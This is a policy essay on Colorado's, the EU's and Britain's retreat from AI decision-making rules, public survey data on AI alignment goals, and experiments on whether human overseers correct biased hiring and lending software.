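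Cost and outside pressure better explain why Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, a law firm's account, says that many in the technology industry feared the law would drive companies out of the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own. These concerns led to the bipartisan committee that recommended the new version. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop the 2024 law, particularly its requirements on discrimination, and the Justice Department had moved to join the case.

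The federal campaign continued after the repeal of Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a July proposal still singled out the ban. The federal government is already arguing that the people who check for bias are partisan, a belief that the table lists as one that could undercut audits. It is less clear that voters accept this argument. Only 16% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

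What remains of the Colorado law is also under pressure. Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. He asks the state to postpone companies' obligations until at least 12 months after it publishes the final rules or, failing that, to phase them in. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding.

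Even without a delay, enforcement will be gentle. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action, and the law gives people no new right to sue. The right to a human decision has survived in Colorado, but how much it protects people will depend on whether officials enforce it.

### The EU's delay and Britain's relaxation

The EU's AI Act treats many systems used in courts, policing and benefits offices as high-risk. Their providers must check the data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's June press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, they will instead start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation came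 into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The Council's reasons for a delay were competitiveness and legal certainty. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late, which gave a delay some practical justification. Public demand was not among the Council's reasons, and the limited evidence suggests that people wanted the opposite. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. In all six countries, respondents did not want technology companies to develop AI without government restrictions, and they strongly supported a right for users to complain.

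That was more than a year before the delay, but opinion doesn't seem to have turned against regulation. In December 2025, people in the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, including Germany, strongly agreed that AI requires regulation. Neither survey included a question about postponing rules. AlgoSoc's respondents also wanted regulation to cover only high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent about their preferences, so people who support regulation in principle may not be very angry about a 16-month delay.

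The EU has kept its existing bans and added one on AI that creates sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material, which doesn't fit the idea that bans are fragile. The new ban is probably more secure than one on police facial recognition because hardly anyone openly defends such material, whereas many voters accept police arguments for facial recognition. If so, a ban lasts when almost everybody finds the use itself repugnant, and is vulnerable when its main justification is that the software might be biased.

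Britain moved in the same direction as Colorado. Its law had generally prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by computer alone, unless a contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits such decisions in most circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

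Ministers relaxed the rules to encourage growth and innovation. The previous Conservative government had proposed much the same thing in a bill that lapsed before the 2024 election, and Labour revived the idea, so the change of government didn't cause the relaxation. Meanwhile, public concern about AI in welfare assessment seems to have risen.

Legislators in both Colorado and Britain weakened rules that restrict an organisation before it makes a decision, but kept rights that a person can use afterwards. One likely reason is that these rights cost companies less. A company must pay for an impact assessment even if nobody complains, but it pays for human review only when someone requests it, and many people never will. These rights are also easier to explain to voters. Two cases can't establish a general rule, though, and the EU delayed the duty to provide human oversight along with other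 requirements.

Lobbying, cost and competition between governments explain the changes in Colorado, the EU and Britain better than any loss of public support does. A rule's popularity is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last, unless voters notice when it is removed. The legislators may still have been right to make the changes. A law that companies can't follow or regulators can't enforce may protect nobody, and people who tell a pollster they want strict rules have rarely considered what those rules would cost.

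### Which goals people want AI to serve

If too few people support bias rules for them to last, it might help to attach the rules to something more people care about. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) compares four goals that developers might pursue in alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans through online panels. Respondents rated how important each goal was to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

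| Goal | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety: preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful output | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Reducing bias ranked third in both countries. In the United States it was close behind safety, and the clearer gap was between the top three goals and the aspirational goal of portraying society as it ought to be. In Germany, reducing bias was about halfway between safety and the promotion of social values. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that support declines as goals become more contested, because correcting bias requires a judgement about what a fair picture of the world looks like.

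Women rated bias mitigation about a third of a point higher than men did, and the gap was larger in the United States than in Germany. Supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated it higher than other people did. Strong supporters of free speech also rated it slightly higher, which is surprising if they see correcting a chatbot's output as censorship. The researchers think people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech.

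People who used AI more also rated all four goals as more important, especially in Germany. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British experiment in which using ChatGPT reduced support for government limits, because a satisfied user could easily care more about a product being accurate and fair while wanting less regulation of it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results are therefore only indirect evidence about support for regulation. Their questions were about choosing a service, and people can choose a chatbot but not the software that scores them for bail.

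The survey is also more than two years old, and the closest recent figures cover only safety. In September 2026, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats said that safety should take priority over innovation. If the survey's ranking still holds, an audit that checks accuracy, security and bias together should keep more supporters than one that checks only for bias. Virginia's facial-recognition law, which combines an accuracy threshold with a comparison between groups, shows how legislators might write such a rule. However, an agency could publicise a good accuracy figure and say little about the differences between groups.

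### Does human oversight correct bias?

Human oversight is popular because people believe that humans will notice when software is unfair and overrule it. The best test of this belief is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In its experiment, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany chose which applicants to hire or lend money to.

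The applicants were 528 real people who, in February 2023, had done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could return or keep money that someone had lent them. The researchers trained two kinds of software on the results to predict who would do well. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and so strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

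Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. One group worked without AI, another saw grades from the fair version, and another saw grades from the generic version. Professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers explicitly told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no apparent effect, as professionals were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic version, they discriminated against women and Italians. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough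 to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The professionals often overrode the software. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the peer-reviewed version, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals chose an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the software graded that person well above the other. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Their overrides did not remove the software's bias. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

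In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. An overseer in a benefits office might be just as reluctant to challenge a target for reducing fraud. The fair version was also less accurate, scoring 0.85 in the lending task compared with 0.92 for the generic one. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not keep back separate data for testing. Anyone judged on results therefore has a reason to prefer the generic version, even though it is biased.

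The stakes were small, with average earnings of about six euros or less, and choosing between two strangers is different from reviewing one claimant's file. Still, the experiment tests the assumptions behind human oversight laws more directly than any opinion poll can. It also shows why oversight is hard to define. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes California's new rules on automated decisions by businesses, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. The rules don't cover a system if a person understands its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The professionals in the experiment arguably met all of these conditions, but the biased software still influenced them.

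### Does oversight make flawed tools acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against relying on human oversight in a 2022 article on 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that most people can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice from the algorithms, reject good advice and struggle to tell the difference. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check lets governments adopt faulty or controversial tools that the public might otherwise have refused, and lets agencies blame the caseworker who approved a decision when it goes wrong.

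Green did not measure public opinion, but other research supports this part of his argument. People who learned from Longoni and colleagues that a benefits algorithm had failed in one state expected fewer mistakes in another state if a person made the final decision there. Human oversight evidently reassures people, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this reassurance isn't always justified, at least for bias. Combining these findings is an inference, since nobody has shown the same people both the promise of oversight and the evidence about how it performs.

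Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit this evidence to democratic review. This could help the human oversight rule last. If support for the rule depends on believing that officials catch mistakes, as the table suggests, an agency that tests this in advance is less likely to suffer a scandal that shows they don't.

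People sometimes do catch an AI tool's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information about the family that the tool had not used properly, so they could see that the score didn't match the case. Bias is harder to notice than individual errors, because a caseworker sees one file at a time and no single file shows that the software has flagged one group too often.

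Regulators tend to reply that oversight fails when it is symbolic, and that the law should require more. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to "a merely procedural formality". This definition is sensible, but it describes a goal without showing that overseers can achieve it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further and argues that the law should require continuous assessment of whether human control is effective. Otherwise, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

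Legislators can also defend human oversight without claiming that it reduces bias. Some people want a human involved so that they can explain themselves to somebody or hold somebody responsible. An official can serve either purpose without being a better judge than the software, and in the experiments on judges, people did hold the official responsible for following an algorithm. On this view, Green is right that oversight is a poor test for discrimination, but legislators should keep it and add a check that covers many decisions at once, such as a bias audit.

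A more practical objection to Green is that governments may not wait for proof. California's counties adopted risk scores without a statewide vote, and the Dutch education agency used its student-grant score for over ten years before its discrimination came to light. If agencies will use these tools anyway, removing weak oversight could leave people with no oversight at all. This objection is strongest where officials have time and real power to overrule the software. It is weakest where legislators agreed to the tool mainly because of the human check.
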